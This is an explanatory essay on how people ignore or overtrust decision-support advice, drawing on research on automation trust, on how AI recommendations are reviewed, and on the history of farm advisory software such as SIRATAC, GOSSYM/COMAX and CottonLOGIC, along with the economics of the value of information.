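# Why Advice Is Ignored or Overtrusted: What Farm Decision Support Teaches About Human Review of AI Recommendations

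## What it means to rely on advice well

A decision support system is software that uses data and a model to give information or a recommendation to the person making a decision. Some recommend when farmers should spray a crop. Others, many now built on artificial intelligence (AI), recommend which claims officials should pay or which applications they should refuse. People can err by ignoring advice that would have helped them or by accepting advice whose errors they should have caught.

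Suppose a potato grower subscribes to an accurate forecast of late blight, a disease that spreads in damp weather, but never opens it and sprays every seven days, even in weeks when the risk is close to nil. Now suppose an official in a benefits office receives AI recommendations to grant or refuse claims and accepts every recommendation, including those where the software misread a payslip. Both cases have real counterparts. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, describes paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. It also describes the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who failed to step in when a navigation system malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground.

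### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Trust is a person's belief or attitude about how far an adviser can be depended on, while reliance is whether the person follows the advice. The two cases show how the grower and the official act on advice, but they don't establish that the grower trusts too little or the official too much. The grower may think the forecast is excellent and still spray on Mondays because that is when the contractor comes. The official may think the software is mediocre and approve its output because eighty files are waiting.

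In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) describe a client who does not trust a bank adviser but follows the adviser's advice because it is the best option available. Someone can also trust an adviser in general but decide that a particular piece of advice is mistaken. Whether people follow advice also depends on time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence, which is why *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) calls trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance.

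In one experiment, reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of how much they relied on an AI system had a moderate correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed its advice. The ratings therefore account for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A satisfaction survey among reviewers would be rather weak evidence of what they do with the recommendations, and even weaker evidence of whether they are right to do it.

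*Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 16 people about AI use in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector. It separates adoption (choosing to consult a tool regularly) from reliance on what the tool recommends. A grower who never opens the forecast never gets to the stage of weighing it. Laboratory studies mostly miss this failure, because the experimenter puts the advice in front of the participant.

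### Calibrated trust

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on aircraft and industrial automation. In *Human Factors* in 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the use of automation, in which operators voluntarily switch it on or off, from three ways it goes wrong. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect, and they found that false alarms commonly cause it. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who work alongside it, whose jobs become whatever the machine does not do. The benefits official may well have a job like that.

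Lee and See asked what sort of trust would prevent misuse and disuse. They adopted the idea of calibration, which they credit to Muir (1987) and Lee and Moray (1994). Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the automation's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Lee and See added resolution, which is how finely trust tracks differences in capability, and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment or only to the system as a whole.

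The refinements matter because a person's trust can match an adviser's average accuracy and still be wrong in each kind of case. The blight forecast might be right 95% of the time for fields near the weather station and 65% of the time in a sheltered valley. A grower with half the land in each place who assumes the forecast is 80% accurate everywhere has the average right, but trusts it too little near the station and too much in the valley. From here on, calibrated trust means trust that rises and falls with how often the adviser is right in the kind of case at hand.

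### Four outcomes

Once the right answer is known, a single piece of advice can end in four ways.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Right advice followed: a good decision | Right advice rejected: under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Wrong advice followed: over-reliance, if the person could have done better alone | Wrong advice rejected: an error caught |

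Under-reliance means rejecting or never consulting advice that would have improved the decision. Ignoring an accurate forecast is therefore not under-reliance if the forecast would not have moved the probability of blight across the grower's action threshold, the point above which spraying pays better than waiting. Over-reliance means following wrong advice when one could have done better without it. Under-reliance is related to algorithm aversion, a preference for human advice over an algorithm that performs as well or better, and over-reliance is related to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of doing one's own checking.

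The table leaves out what the person would have decided alone. If the official would have granted a claim anyway and the software also recommends granting it, their agreement doesn't show that the official relied on the software. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to decide first, then show them the advice and let them revise. They count only the cases where the first decision and the advice differ. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this two-step design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. They also found that 20 of the 22 used novices, so most of what researchers know about appropriate reliance comes from people with no professional stake in the task.

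Among professionals too, agreeing with advice is different from being influenced by it. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 medical practitioners in four diagnostic settings. Clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81% of cases, but the AI's effect on the quality of decisions varied a good deal between settings. When reading MRI scans, clinicians tended to stick to wrong first judgements when the AI was right.

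### How far advice moves a person

For numerical decisions there is a finer measure than followed or rejected. The weight of advice is how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice, as a share of the distance between them:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a wheat grower plans to apply 200 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, the software advises 150, and the grower settles on 180. The weight of advice is (180 − 200) / (150 − 200) = 0.4, which means the grower moved two fifths of the way from the original plan to the software's advice. A value of 0 means the advice had no effect, and a value of 1 means the person adopted it entirely. The measure is undefined when the first estimate already equals the advice.

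Campagner and colleagues trace the measure to Harvey and Fischer in 1997 and Yaniv in 2004, and write it with absolute values, which discards the sign. The sign is worth keeping because it shows whether a grower moved toward the advice or away from it. A grower who reacts to the advice by going up to 210 scores −0.2 on the formula above. With absolute values, that grower scores 0.2, the same as one who came down to 190.

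Neither version shows whether moving was wise. The grower should have gone below 180 if the best rate for that field was 160, but should have ignored the software and raised the rate if the best was 210.

### One thousand recommendations

Organisations that check on their reviewers often look at the override rate, which is the share of recommendations that reviewers reject or change. This rate is easy to collect but can reveal little, as a small example shows.

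Suppose an AI system issues 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and three officials each review the full set. Ames rejects none, Brook rejects 50 at random, and Cole reads the files and rejects 50, including 30 of the wrong ones. Since one recommendation in twenty is wrong, Brook's rejections catch 2.5 errors on average. Rejecting a yes-or-no recommendation reverses it, so each rejection of a correct one creates an error.

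| Reviewer | Override rate | Errors caught | Right advice rejected | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 0% | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Brook | 5% | 2.5 | 47.5 | 95 |
| Cole | 5% | 30 | 20 | 40 |

Brook and Cole have the same override rate, but Brook makes more than twice as many wrong decisions. Brook also does worse than Ames, who never overrides a recommendation. If a manager worried about Ames's record and required reviewers to reject 5% of recommendations, to match the known error rate, they could end up performing as badly as Brook.

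The two kinds of mistake rarely do equal harm, which affects whether Brook and Cole do better than Ames. Brook's random rejection turns away 19 right recommendations for every wrong one, so it is better than Ames's blanket approval only if accepting a wrong recommendation does more than 19 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Cole's review is better than blanket approval if accepting a wrong recommendation does more than two thirds as much harm as rejecting a right one.

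Cole and Brook differ in which recommendations they reject. Cole rejects 60% of the wrong ones (30 of 50) and about 2% of the right ones (20 of 950), while Brook rejects 5% of each. Dividing the rejection rate for wrong recommendations by the rate for right ones gives a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable a rejection is when the recommendation is wrong than when it is right. Cole's ratio is 28.5. Brook's is 1, so a rejection by Brook carries no information about whether the recommendation is wrong.

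The ratio is also not enough on its own, so both rates are needed. A reviewer who rejects one wrong recommendation, accepts the other 49, and rejects no correct ones has an infinite ratio.

Review is meaningful when it can change the outcome and rejects wrong advice much more often than right advice. Brook fails the second condition. Cole would fail the first if a supervisor routinely reinstated the recommendations that Cole rejects. Rubber-stamping means approving recommendations without an examination that could have led to a different decision. A count of approvals does not prove rubber-stamping, because a careful reviewer who received 1,000 correct recommendations would also reject none. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that a high correction rate is not necessarily a sign of desirable oversight either, and calls for reasons for rejection, time spent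 and reviews of individual cases alongside the numbers.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define the distinction statistically by comparing a real decision-maker with an ideal one who has the same information and uses it perfectly. Part of the shortfall, which they call reliance loss, comes from accepting the AI's recommendation too often or too rarely when it conflicts with the person's own judgement. The rest, discrimination loss, comes from accepting it in the wrong cases. The two losses need different remedies. A reviewer who misjudges the system's accuracy may only need to see its track record, but one who cannot tell good recommendations from bad needs better information or more reason to look at it.

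Guo and colleagues also measure both losses in payoff instead of counting mistakes. When the payoff is flat, meaning a wide range of choices around the best one earns nearly as much, a reviewer can deviate far from ideal reliance and lose almost nothing.

The invented example of Cole may be optimistic. In one comparison in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong AI advice only about 40% of the time. Cole's performance also depends on errors being detectable from the file, as when a payslip contradicts the software's figure. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if errors follow no detectable pattern, examining cases one by one cannot help, and the best policy is to follow the human or the AI, whichever is more accurate on average. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, which a reviewer can perform only when the relevant cues are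 available and the reviewer can notice and interpret them.

To fill in the table, someone has to know which 50 recommendations were wrong. Vardi and Sedoc (2026) note in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* that for many uses of large language models no such ground truth exists. They instead test whether a recommendation survives repetition, rewording and changes of context, which measures how well supported it is but not whether it is correct. Where the truth can be established, an organisation has to establish it for a sample of both approved and rejected recommendations, because the errors that reviewers missed are all among the approved ones.

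### Why look at farms

Scientists have been building software to advise growers for over forty years, and most of these systems went unused. The grower pays for the wasted spray or the lost crop. Most importantly, growers are usually free to ignore the advice, so their choices are some evidence of what it is worth to them.

A grower can leave a forecast unopened, but people who review AI recommendations often have to respond to them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard that every legal regime relies on, and points to Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation, on human intervention in automated decisions, and Article 14 of its AI Act, on human oversight. A benefits official who sees no point in examining a recommendation still has to act on it, and approving it is usually the least work. An official's perfect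 record of agreement can therefore come from the same indifference that leads a grower to stop using a program.

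## Farm decision support systems and why most went unused

From the late 1970s on, many agricultural scientists thought it was only a matter of time before family farms were managed with decision support software. Farmers first had to own computers, and by the early 2000s most did. *Probing the enigma of the decision support system for farmers* (2002) cites a figure of 75% for Australian grain growers. Hundreds of affordable packages were available by then, but their use had not grown along with computer ownership. McCown (2002) compared the histories of 14 products from nine development efforts and also found low use among farm managers.

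Developers made many of their most determined attempts at decision support for cotton farming. *Farming systems models* (Carberry, Bange and colleagues) lists three systems that public agencies paid for and promoted: SIRATAC in Australia, and GOSSYM/COMAX and CALEX in the United States. None lasted, though parts of SIRATAC went into a later Australian program, CottonLOGIC.

### SIRATAC and CottonLOGIC

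SIRATAC was an online service that advised growers of irrigated cotton on insect control. Someone sampled the insects and developing fruit in each management unit (an area the grower handled as one block) and entered the counts. The program compared these counts with an action threshold for pests or damage and returned a recommendation for that unit.

The area under SIRATAC grew from 1,100 hectares in 1980 to 48,000 in 1985, fell by a third in 1986, then rose to 51,000 in 1987. These figures come from *SIRATAC Database uses and Siratac Ltd. Developments* (Larsen, 1988). Larsen worked for the company that ran the service. By 1987, about a quarter of the cotton industry was using SIRATAC and 35% had used it at some time, so more than a quarter of those who tried it had stopped.

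This was a success by the standards of farm software, but the industry was disappointed. In the year of the record area, the Cotton Research Council's *An investigation of SIRATAC's role in the Australian Cotton Industry* (1987) studied the attitudes of users, non-users and past users to explain a "poor adoption rate". A common complaint was that data entry was complex and slow, and the company responded with a hand-held terminal for use in the field. Larsen also conceded that growers with long experience might do as well without the program.

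Even growers who used SIRATAC did not take all of its advice. *SIRATAC Pest Management Trials* (1988) describes an optional setting that normally saved one or two sprays. It raised the spray threshold early in the season if the crop was ahead of schedule and could lose some flower buds without losing yield. Most growers left it off while the industry was still arguing about how much early protection cotton needs. They may have been right to be careful, although their choice looks like under-reliance. By 1990 researchers had growing doubts about how well cotton recovers from early insect damage, according to CRDC's *Economic Optimisation in SIRATAC* (1990), a report to the industry's research funder.

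SIRATAC's end had as much to do with software engineering as with growers. *Software Engineering of SIRATAC*, by the cotton unit of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reports that the original code had grown through 12 years of patches until nobody could maintain it. A replacement, SIRATAC Plus, was first estimated at $100,000, but the cost rose tenfold, and delays left its software, hardware and biology out of date before it was finished. The company went into liquidation in mid-1989, and the developers abandoned SIRATAC Plus at about the same time. CRDC adds that online systems already looked like a dead end by 1988. Yet a group of users took over the old service and ran it for two more seasons, which suggests they did not think the advice was worthless.

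CSIRO's next programs ran on the user's own computer and grew into CottonLOGIC, which was free to anyone in the industry. Growers and consultants entered insect counts, sprays and other field operations. The program stored these records, produced an end-of-season report and offered models of caterpillar numbers, mite numbers and nitrogen needs. CSIRO's *Continued development and field evaluation of micro-computer cotton management packages* (2003) reports that registered users rose from 200 in 1995 to more than 1,100 by 2002. In a survey with 135 respondents, CottonLOGIC covered 51% of Australia's cotton area in the 2001/02 season. Users kept records with it on 93% of that area and used it for decision support on 69%.

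The survey's own breakdown suggests that people consulted the models less than the 69% figure indicates. The caterpillar model covered 31% of the CottonLOGIC area, the mite model 19% and the nitrogen model 11%, which together make only about 60% even if no field had two of them. The insect identification tool, which is closer to a reference book than to a recommendation, probably accounts for the rest.

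Carberry and colleagues cite an estimate that one in five growers and consultants actively used CottonLOGIC in their decisions. Those users could still account for half the cotton area, since one consultant or large grower covers many hectares. Carberry and colleagues also point out that the use of free software with free support gives little indication of what people would pay for it. The program may still have been a good investment despite low use of the models. CSIRO cites an independent assessment that put the benefits of the pest component at 18.5 times its cost.

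### GOSSYM/COMAX and CALEX

GOSSYM simulates a growing cotton crop. It uses data on sunlight, temperature, rain or irrigation, wind, soil properties and the grower's practices to track carbon, nitrogen and water through the plant and the root zone, and to estimate growth, stress and yield. Growers had trouble using it. Hodges, Whisler and colleagues explain that it lacked a friendly interface and that growers did not know how to plan a set of simulation runs that would help with a decision.

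Scientists at the US Department of Agriculture therefore added COMAX, an expert system, which is a program that imitates a specialist by applying facts and if-then rules. Expert systems were a leading form of artificial intelligence at the time. Lemmon (1986), in *Cotton Crop Management Expert System*, wrote that the objective was to replace an unavailable human expert with a computer. COMAX advised on nitrogen, irrigation and growth regulators (chemicals that hold back leafy growth).

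The combined system started on two farms in 1984 and reached 70 by late 1987. By 1990 more than 100 producers in 12 states had adopted it, and consultants and extension specialists (publicly funded farm advisers) served another 200 to 300. *Cotton Modeling for Climate Change, on-farm Decision Support and Policy Decisions*, by Reddy, Yang and colleagues, gives these figures and describes an early trial on a Mississippi farm. GOSSYM recommended an extra 56 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare and predicted a gain of 224 kilograms of lint, the cotton fibre. The producer had planned to apply none and applied 22, a weight of advice of 22/56, or 0.39. Lint yield rose by 202 kilograms in the hand-picked area and by 129 in the machine-picked area.

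The producer used two fifths of the recommended fertiliser and got 90% of the predicted gain, as measured by the hand-picked cotton. One farm in one season is weak evidence, but it shows that someone who follows only part of the advice can still get most of the benefit.

Reddy and colleagues also cite surveys in which 76% of producers who used the model had changed their nitrogen practices, and users earned $80 more per hectare than producers without a simulation model. The $80 difference is weak evidence that the software raised earnings, because growers who take on a demanding program may well have been better managers to begin with.

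Use of GOSSYM peaked in the early 1990s. Boone and Porter (1997), in *Gossym/Comax*, attribute the decline to the amount of data and time the system required, the cost of hardware and software, and the lack of technical support. Boone, Reddy and colleagues, in *Whatever Happened to GOSSYM?*, trace the lack of support to administrators' worry that helping users was pulling scientists away from research. The administrators set up a separate information unit to do that work. By 1994 GOSSYM had more than 600 registered users, including researchers and extension agents as well as producers. The unit then became a private company and sold the model for the first time. It closed after barely two years, short of both customers and technical support. Support got worse as the price went up, so the episode doesn't show whether growers were unwilling to pay for something they had liked when it was free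 or were put off by the poorer support.

California's system, CALEX/Cotton, contained 14 rule-based "advisors", each covering one practice, such as mite control, weed control, irrigation or replanting. Users entered data from field samples, such as the share of flower buds still on the plant's top five nodes, and the program combined them with daily weather data. It could recommend whether to treat for lygus bugs, schedule the next irrigation or calculate the last date on which replanting a poor stand would pay. Growers could get it free from 1988, with training and monthly user meetings. *CALEX/Cotton* (1990) reports that more than 700 cotton producers had taken advantage of it.

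CALEX was free and well supported. Its developers surveyed users by mail in 1989, and only a quarter replied. Of those, 95% found the program easy to use, but only 50% rated its agronomic advice as fairly or very useful, and only 40% rated its pest advice that highly. People who return a questionnaire are probably keener than those who don't, so the figures for all users may be lower. The developers suggested that pest advice was rated lower because growers can often make a pest decision in the field after a brief look at the samples, whereas irrigation and fertiliser decisions depend on more factors at once.

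### Counting the users

Surveys give very different figures for how many people use decision support, mostly because they asked different people about different things.

*Wither Agricultural DSS?*, by Matthews, Schwarz and colleagues, reports a survey for a Scottish research institute that was thinking of selling its land use planning software. A market research agency posted the nine-question survey, completed in early 1999, to 175 people. The team did not believe it could profitably serve individual farmers, so the survey went to land agents (73 of the 175), estates, utilities, local authorities and other organisations. About 61 replied. Of these, 95% used personal judgement and 34% bought outside services, nearly all from specialist consultants. Three used decision support software. The paper's table gives this as 5%, which is correct for three out of 61, but its text gives 3%, probably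 because the count was mistaken for a percentage.

For *Decision support tools for agriculture* (2016), Rose, Sutherland and colleagues drew a sample of farmers from the official farm register in seven areas of England and Wales. Of the 782 they could reach, 244 agreed to a face-to-face survey. The researchers then held 78 longer interviews, 45 with farmers and 33 with advisers.

WHEATMAN was a program for Australian grain farmers making decisions about winter crops. *An ecology of a DSS* (2002) reviews the program's first 15 years and compares an estimate of the maximum number of users with the number of grain farmers in the region who owned computers.

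| Source | People covered | What counted as a tool | Share using one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthews and colleagues | 61 land agents, estates and other organisations | Decision support software | 5% |
| *An ecology of a DSS* | About 4,500 grain farmers with computers | WHEATMAN only | At most 6% |
| Carberry and colleagues | Australian cotton growers and consultants | CottonLOGIC, in active use | 20% |
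| Rose and colleagues | 244 farmers | Software, apps or paper guidance | 49% |
| Rose and colleagues | 33 advisers | Software, apps or paper guidance | 100% |

Measured use of decision support systems depends largely on how the term is defined. A later version of the Scottish paper, *Wither Agric DSS* (2008), restricts it to computer-based tools, because a broader definition would include any leaflet. Rose and colleagues included paper guidance, and only 28% of their farmers named software among the tools they found most useful. The researchers also listed 395 tools available in the UK, while the farmers and advisers they spoke to were using 73.

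For *Decision support systems in Australian agriculture*, Nguyen, Wegener and Russell emailed open questions in 2005 to 23 specialists who had built or studied these systems, and 19 replied. They agreed that uptake by farmers had been very slow, and one called adoption "abysmal". The explanations they gave are useful because they had watched many projects from the inside, but the explanations reflect the developers' view of why farmers didn't use the systems.

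### Effort and timing

Time mattered a good deal to Nguyen's respondents. A farmer may need a planning program twice a year and have to relearn it each time, while an adviser runs the same program for many clients. Suppose staying competent takes ten hours a year. A farmer who uses the program twice spends five hours learning per use, while an adviser who runs it twice for each of seven clients spends about 43 minutes per use. The same software can therefore be worth learning for an adviser but not for a farmer.

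The CottonLOGIC team measured part of this burden when it developed a version for hand-held computers. Entering insect counts on the device took considerably longer on average than writing them on a card with a pencil, although a skilled user could be just as fast. Transferring the data to a desktop computer then took 45% less time than typing in the cards. New users therefore spent extra time in the field to save time later in the office, and the device was not worth having until they became faster with it.

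Farmers also need advice when and where they make decisions. Even correct pest advice from a desktop program is useless to a grower who has already ordered the spray. Many of the farmers in Rose's interviews made snap decisions in a field or on a hillside, often without a phone signal. Advisers did more of their work in an office and found software easier to fit in. One early user of the hand-held CottonLOGIC liked carrying the field's history in a pocket and being able to decide without going home first.

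But effort explains less than one might expect. Lack of computers was the obvious obstacle early in WHEATMAN's history, yet at most 250 farmers used the program even as computer ownership on grain farms in the region rose from 5% to 75%. Farmers and extension agronomists also contributed a great deal to WHEATMAN from its early days, so its low use doesn't fit the common complaint, shared by Nguyen's respondents, that scientists design software without consulting farmers. *An ecology of a DSS* concludes that good design, hardware and user involvement may help to explain why the project lasted so long, but were not enough to make use widespread. It attributes the limited use mainly to how farmers see dryland farming and the particular decisions that WHEATMAN addressed.

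### Whose decision it is

McCown distinguishes software that acts as a proxy for the manager's decision from software that serves as a tool in making it. With a proxy nitrogen program, the grower enters soil and crop data and receives a rate to apply. A tool would show the grower what 100, 150 or 200 kilograms would probably yield in a dry year and in a wet one, and leave the choice of rate and risk to the grower. In McCown's cases, some elaborate expert systems bypassed family farmers' own decision process, and the farmers did not use them. Software that served as a tool in a modified decision process did better.

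McCown, Hochman and Carberry recount in *In Search of Effective Simulation-Based Intervention in Farm Management* that managers had ignored optimising models from operations research for about thirty years before decision support systems appeared in the 1970s. The new systems were supposed to be tools, but developers went back to working out what a rational farmer ought to do. McCown and colleagues find an explanation from Arie de Geus, a former Shell manager, most plausible. De Geus wrote that people "trust only their own understanding of their world as the basis for their actions", and had never met a decision maker willing to act on someone else's model of a situation for which the decision maker would have to answer.

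Matthews and colleagues apply this to ration programs and accounting packages, which sold relatively well, perhaps because they let farmers take over work that had depended on feed merchants or bookkeepers. These programs are no less technical than a pest model, but they leave the farmer with more control than before.

GOSSYM, a simulator that could answer any "what if" question, left growers in charge, but they did not know which questions to ask, and the developers had to add an expert system to set up the runs for them. Nobody has compared the two kinds of software by randomly assigning them to similar growers, so the tools that did better in McCown's comparison may have done so because they were simpler or dealt with problems that bothered farmers more.

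A program can also be designed around a goal that the farmer does not have. Of the 18 capabilities that Matthews and colleagues asked about, optimisation towards a single objective came last. It was wanted by 21%, even though the questionnaire gave maximising profit as the example. The most popular were information about protected areas and other public designations (67%), land use plans on maps (65%) and details of grants (63%). This ranking conflicted with what the team wanted to do as scientists. Several of Nguyen's respondents described the same mismatch, saying that researchers build their own way of making decisions into the software and assume that farmers decide the same way.

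Rose and colleagues found that farmers and advisers widely used one program for planning nutrient applications, although many of them disliked it. One adviser called it "a beast", and another felt like throwing it out of the window but kept it because having it made inspections much less worrying. The researchers concluded that help with compliance seemed to outweigh many of the other 14 factors they identified, including ease of use. People who use the program for compliance do not necessarily rely on its recommendations, so a count of users would make it look successful without showing whether anyone spread less fertiliser because of it.

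### When the project ends

Nguyen's respondents described a pattern common to many publicly funded programs. A grant pays for the first version and perhaps the second. Then the money runs out, the researchers move to other projects, and nobody updates the software as operating systems and farming practice change. One respondent recalled that Australia's grains research funder had once refused to pay for research unless it produced a decision support system, a rule that leads researchers to build software whether or not anyone has asked for it.

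Popular programs were also hard to maintain. In 2003, when CottonLOGIC had more than 1,100 registered users, CSIRO warned that current operating systems no longer supported its programming environment and that the program might soon stop working. Fixing this would take considerable resources for two years without any visible result, and it is hard to persuade a funder that wants innovation to pay for such work. Growers are probably sensible to hesitate before building their routines around a free research program.

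Still, abandonment is partly a result of low use as well as a cause of it, because a program with many paying customers can usually find someone to maintain it. WHEATMAN's developers kept working on it for 15 years and it still had few regular users, so a longer grant would not have saved every system.

### Was it a failure?

McCown views disuse more favourably, concluding in a review that in many cases farmers learned from a system and could then stop using it without loss. McCown and colleagues give an example from FARMSCAPE, a project in which scientists ran crop simulations in discussion with farmers. Ten years after taking part, one farmer no longer had access to the simulator but still applied a rule about soil water learned from it. While neighbours were preparing to plant with 30 centimetres of moist soil, this farmer waited for 60 to 70 centimetres before sowing sorghum, and for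 more before sowing cotton.

Larsen made a similar claim about SIRATAC in 1988. Only a quarter of the industry was using it, but its principles of pest management had become well established, and growers treated it as a standard of good practice.

It is hard to judge how far to believe this. Most of the evidence comes from people who built the systems, and they would rather believe they had taught farmers something than that they had wasted the money. The records also don't distinguish lapsed users who learned everything useful from those who learned nothing. One could tell them apart by comparing former users' later decisions with those of similar farmers who never tried the program. For example, if former SIRATAC users sprayed closer to its thresholds than their neighbours did, they had learned something.

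Whether a farmer can stop using a program "without loss" also depends on how quickly the facts change. The amount of water a soil can hold changes little over decades, so a farmer can keep using a rule learned once. But insecticides become less effective as pests develop resistance. Each season, Siratac Ltd. recalculated how well each chemical worked and updated the program. A grower who had memorised the 1985 advice would have missed those updates.

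Counting the farmers who use the software also leaves out their advisers. *An ecology of a DSS* reports that although so few farmers ran WHEATMAN, it had a significant effect on the way many advisers structured their thinking and on much of their advice. All 33 advisers in Rose's interviews used decision support regularly, and some said their clients did not see using such tools as part of a farmer's role. McCown had predicted something like this in a review that ends with four more modest futures for the software: small tools for tactical decisions, simulators for consultants, simulators for group learning, and formal systems that help regulators constrain and document what farmers do. Rose and colleagues' findings in Britain 14 years later fit two of these rather well, since advisers ran the software and farmers kept a program they disliked to satisfy the inspector.

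The expectation that most farmers would sit down at a computer and let it guide their management clearly failed. Some of the non-use was reasonable. Nguyen's experts commonly answered that farmers can make good decisions without these systems. In the Scottish survey, 56 of about 61 respondents were fairly or very satisfied with the methods they had. A farmer who worked with McCown and colleagues compared decision support to a doctor, whom people need when they are sick but not when they are "travelling well enough". Because the main problem changes, from pests one year to drought or prices the next, a program for any single problem is useful only occasionally.

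### Steering a tractor and setting a fertiliser rate

Farmers have been willing to adopt other technology. Carberry and colleagues noted in 2002 that Australian cotton growers were taking up genetically engineered varieties, self-steering tractors and variable-rate applicators, while the industry was still arguing about decision support after 25 years of development and promotion. Steering guidance has since spread widely. Advice on varying fertiliser across a field has lagged behind, although machinery that can vary the rate is on the market.

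A guidance system holds the tractor on a line that the driver has chosen. The driver can see within minutes whether the rows are straight and can take the wheel if they are not. There is little data to enter, and nobody disputes the goal. Before a variable-rate applicator is useful, though, someone has to map the field, sample the soil or study past yields, and decide how much each part should get. The result appears months later at harvest, mixed with the effects of weather, pests and everything else that season. CottonLOGIC's nitrogen model faced a similar difficulty, even though it didn't vary the rate within a field. Trials on commercial farms had shown that its recommendations could save a significant amount of fertiliser without losing yield, but people used it on only 11% of the CottonLOGIC area.

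Farmers let machines steer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they simply refuse to give up control. They seem willing to hand over a task when they have set the goal and can see at once whether the machine is meeting it. To follow a recommended fertiliser rate, they have to accept somebody else's judgement about the field and wait a season to find out whether it was sound, and even then they get no clear answer.

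*Optimising decision support tools for the agricultural sector* cites almost three decades of studies and reports that uptake of decision support was still low in the 2020s. It attributes this to cost relative to benefit, complexity, and tools that don't address the actual problem. Growers have continued to use human advisers. In Ryan's *Qualitative Report on the 2022-23 cotton season*, 60 consultants answered questions about their own practices and those of the 393 growers they represented. The survey covered 43% of Australia's cotton production.

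## When ignoring accurate advice is the right choice

Some farmers who ignored decision support probably lost nothing by it. Advice is useful only if it can lead someone to act differently and get a better result, and even accurate advice often can't.

### What advice is worth

In *Thinking like an economist 6*, from Pannell Discussions, the economist David Pannell explains the standard way of valuing information. His example is a farmer who is considering spreading lime on acid soil and can pay for an acidity test first. The test's value depends on what the farmer would do without it, what the farmer might do differently after seeing the result, and how much that would change the payoff. The farmer has to decide whether to buy the test before seeing the result, so the calculation covers every possible result, weighted by its probability.

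In words, the value of information is the expected payoff from choosing after seeing the information, minus the expected payoff from the best choice without it. In symbols:

V = Σₛ P(s) × maxₐ E[payoff of a | s] − maxₐ E[payoff of a]

Here s is a possible test result, P(s) is its probability, and a is an action, such as liming the field or leaving it alone. The term maxₐ means choosing the action with the highest expected payoff.

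If the farmer would apply lime regardless of the test result, the two halves of the formula are equal and V is zero, however precise the test. V can't be negative, because a farmer who understands the result is free to disregard it. But V leaves out the price of the test and the time it takes, so a test with a small positive V may still not be worth doing. Pannell adds that the value of monitoring often drops sharply after a few measurements, sometimes after one, because the farmer has already learned most of what there is to learn.

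Farmers closely track rainfall and prices, which are easy to measure and have large, well-understood effects on which option pays best. Pannell argues that environmental indicators usually lack several of these features, and that this helps explain why farmers monitor them less than advocates would like.

### Why being roughly right is often enough

Much farm software advises on quantities, such as how much nitrogen or lime to apply. Let π(x) be the profit from applying a rate x, and let x* be the most profitable rate. Close to x*, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

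π(x) ≈ π(x*) + π′(x*)(x − x*) + ½π″(x*)(x − x*)²

At the top of a smooth curve the slope π′(x*) is zero, so the middle term disappears. The curve bends downwards there, so π″(x*) is negative, and the profit lost by choosing x instead of x* is

loss ≈ ½ |π″(x*)| (x − x*)²

The loss grows with the square of the error, so a farmer who halves the error removes three quarters of the loss, and one already close to the best rate has very little to gain.

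Pannell Discussions' *Thinking like an economist 24* gives an example from the Western Australian wheatbelt. The most profitable rate of lime was 2.7 tonnes per hectare, but any rate from 1.8 to 4.3 tonnes, or from a third too little to nearly 60% too much, gave a return within 5% of the maximum. If the loss is 5% at 1.8 tonnes, the quadratic formula gives a loss of about 0.6% at 2.4 tonnes, so a program that correctly moved a farmer from 2.4 to 2.7 would barely increase the return. The formula is only approximate over such distances, as the wider range above the optimum shows. Liming at a sensible rate was still far better than not liming at all.

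In 1975, agricultural scientists argued about flat payoffs, where profit changes little near the optimum. Jardine had observed that stocking two thirds of the optimal number of animals per hectare gives about 90% of the best gross margin, which is revenue minus variable costs. If profit follows a parabola from zero with no animals up to its maximum at the optimum, stocking a third too few loses (1/3)², or 11%, of that maximum, which nearly matches his figure. Jardine reported that agronomists who saw flat profit curves for fertiliser reacted with "complete disbelief, blank incomprehension, incipient terror". Anderson replied that agricultural economists had always known about such curves. Pannell later searched thirty years of economics journals and found only brief mentions of the subject.

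In *Flat Earth Economics* (2006), Pannell concluded that information for refining a decision is often worth little, and so are precision farming tools that adjust input rates. In Babcock and Pautsch's model of 12 Iowa counties, varying the fertiliser rate within fields, instead of using one rate, raised returns over fertiliser costs by $1.52 to $7.43 an acre. The farmer would still have to pay for the soil maps and equipment out of that gain. Flat payoffs are therefore another reason, besides the slow and noisy feedback, why farmers took up self-steering tractors sooner than variable-rate advice.

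A better crop variety raises the whole profit curve, so a farmer gains from it even without using it optimally, whereas information about an existing technology only moves the farmer along the same curve. Pannell Discussions' *New knowledge or new technology* therefore recommends that farm advisory services concentrate on unfamiliar technologies and on cases where farmers are badly mistaken, because those farmers start far from the peak of the curve.

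### When better decisions do pay

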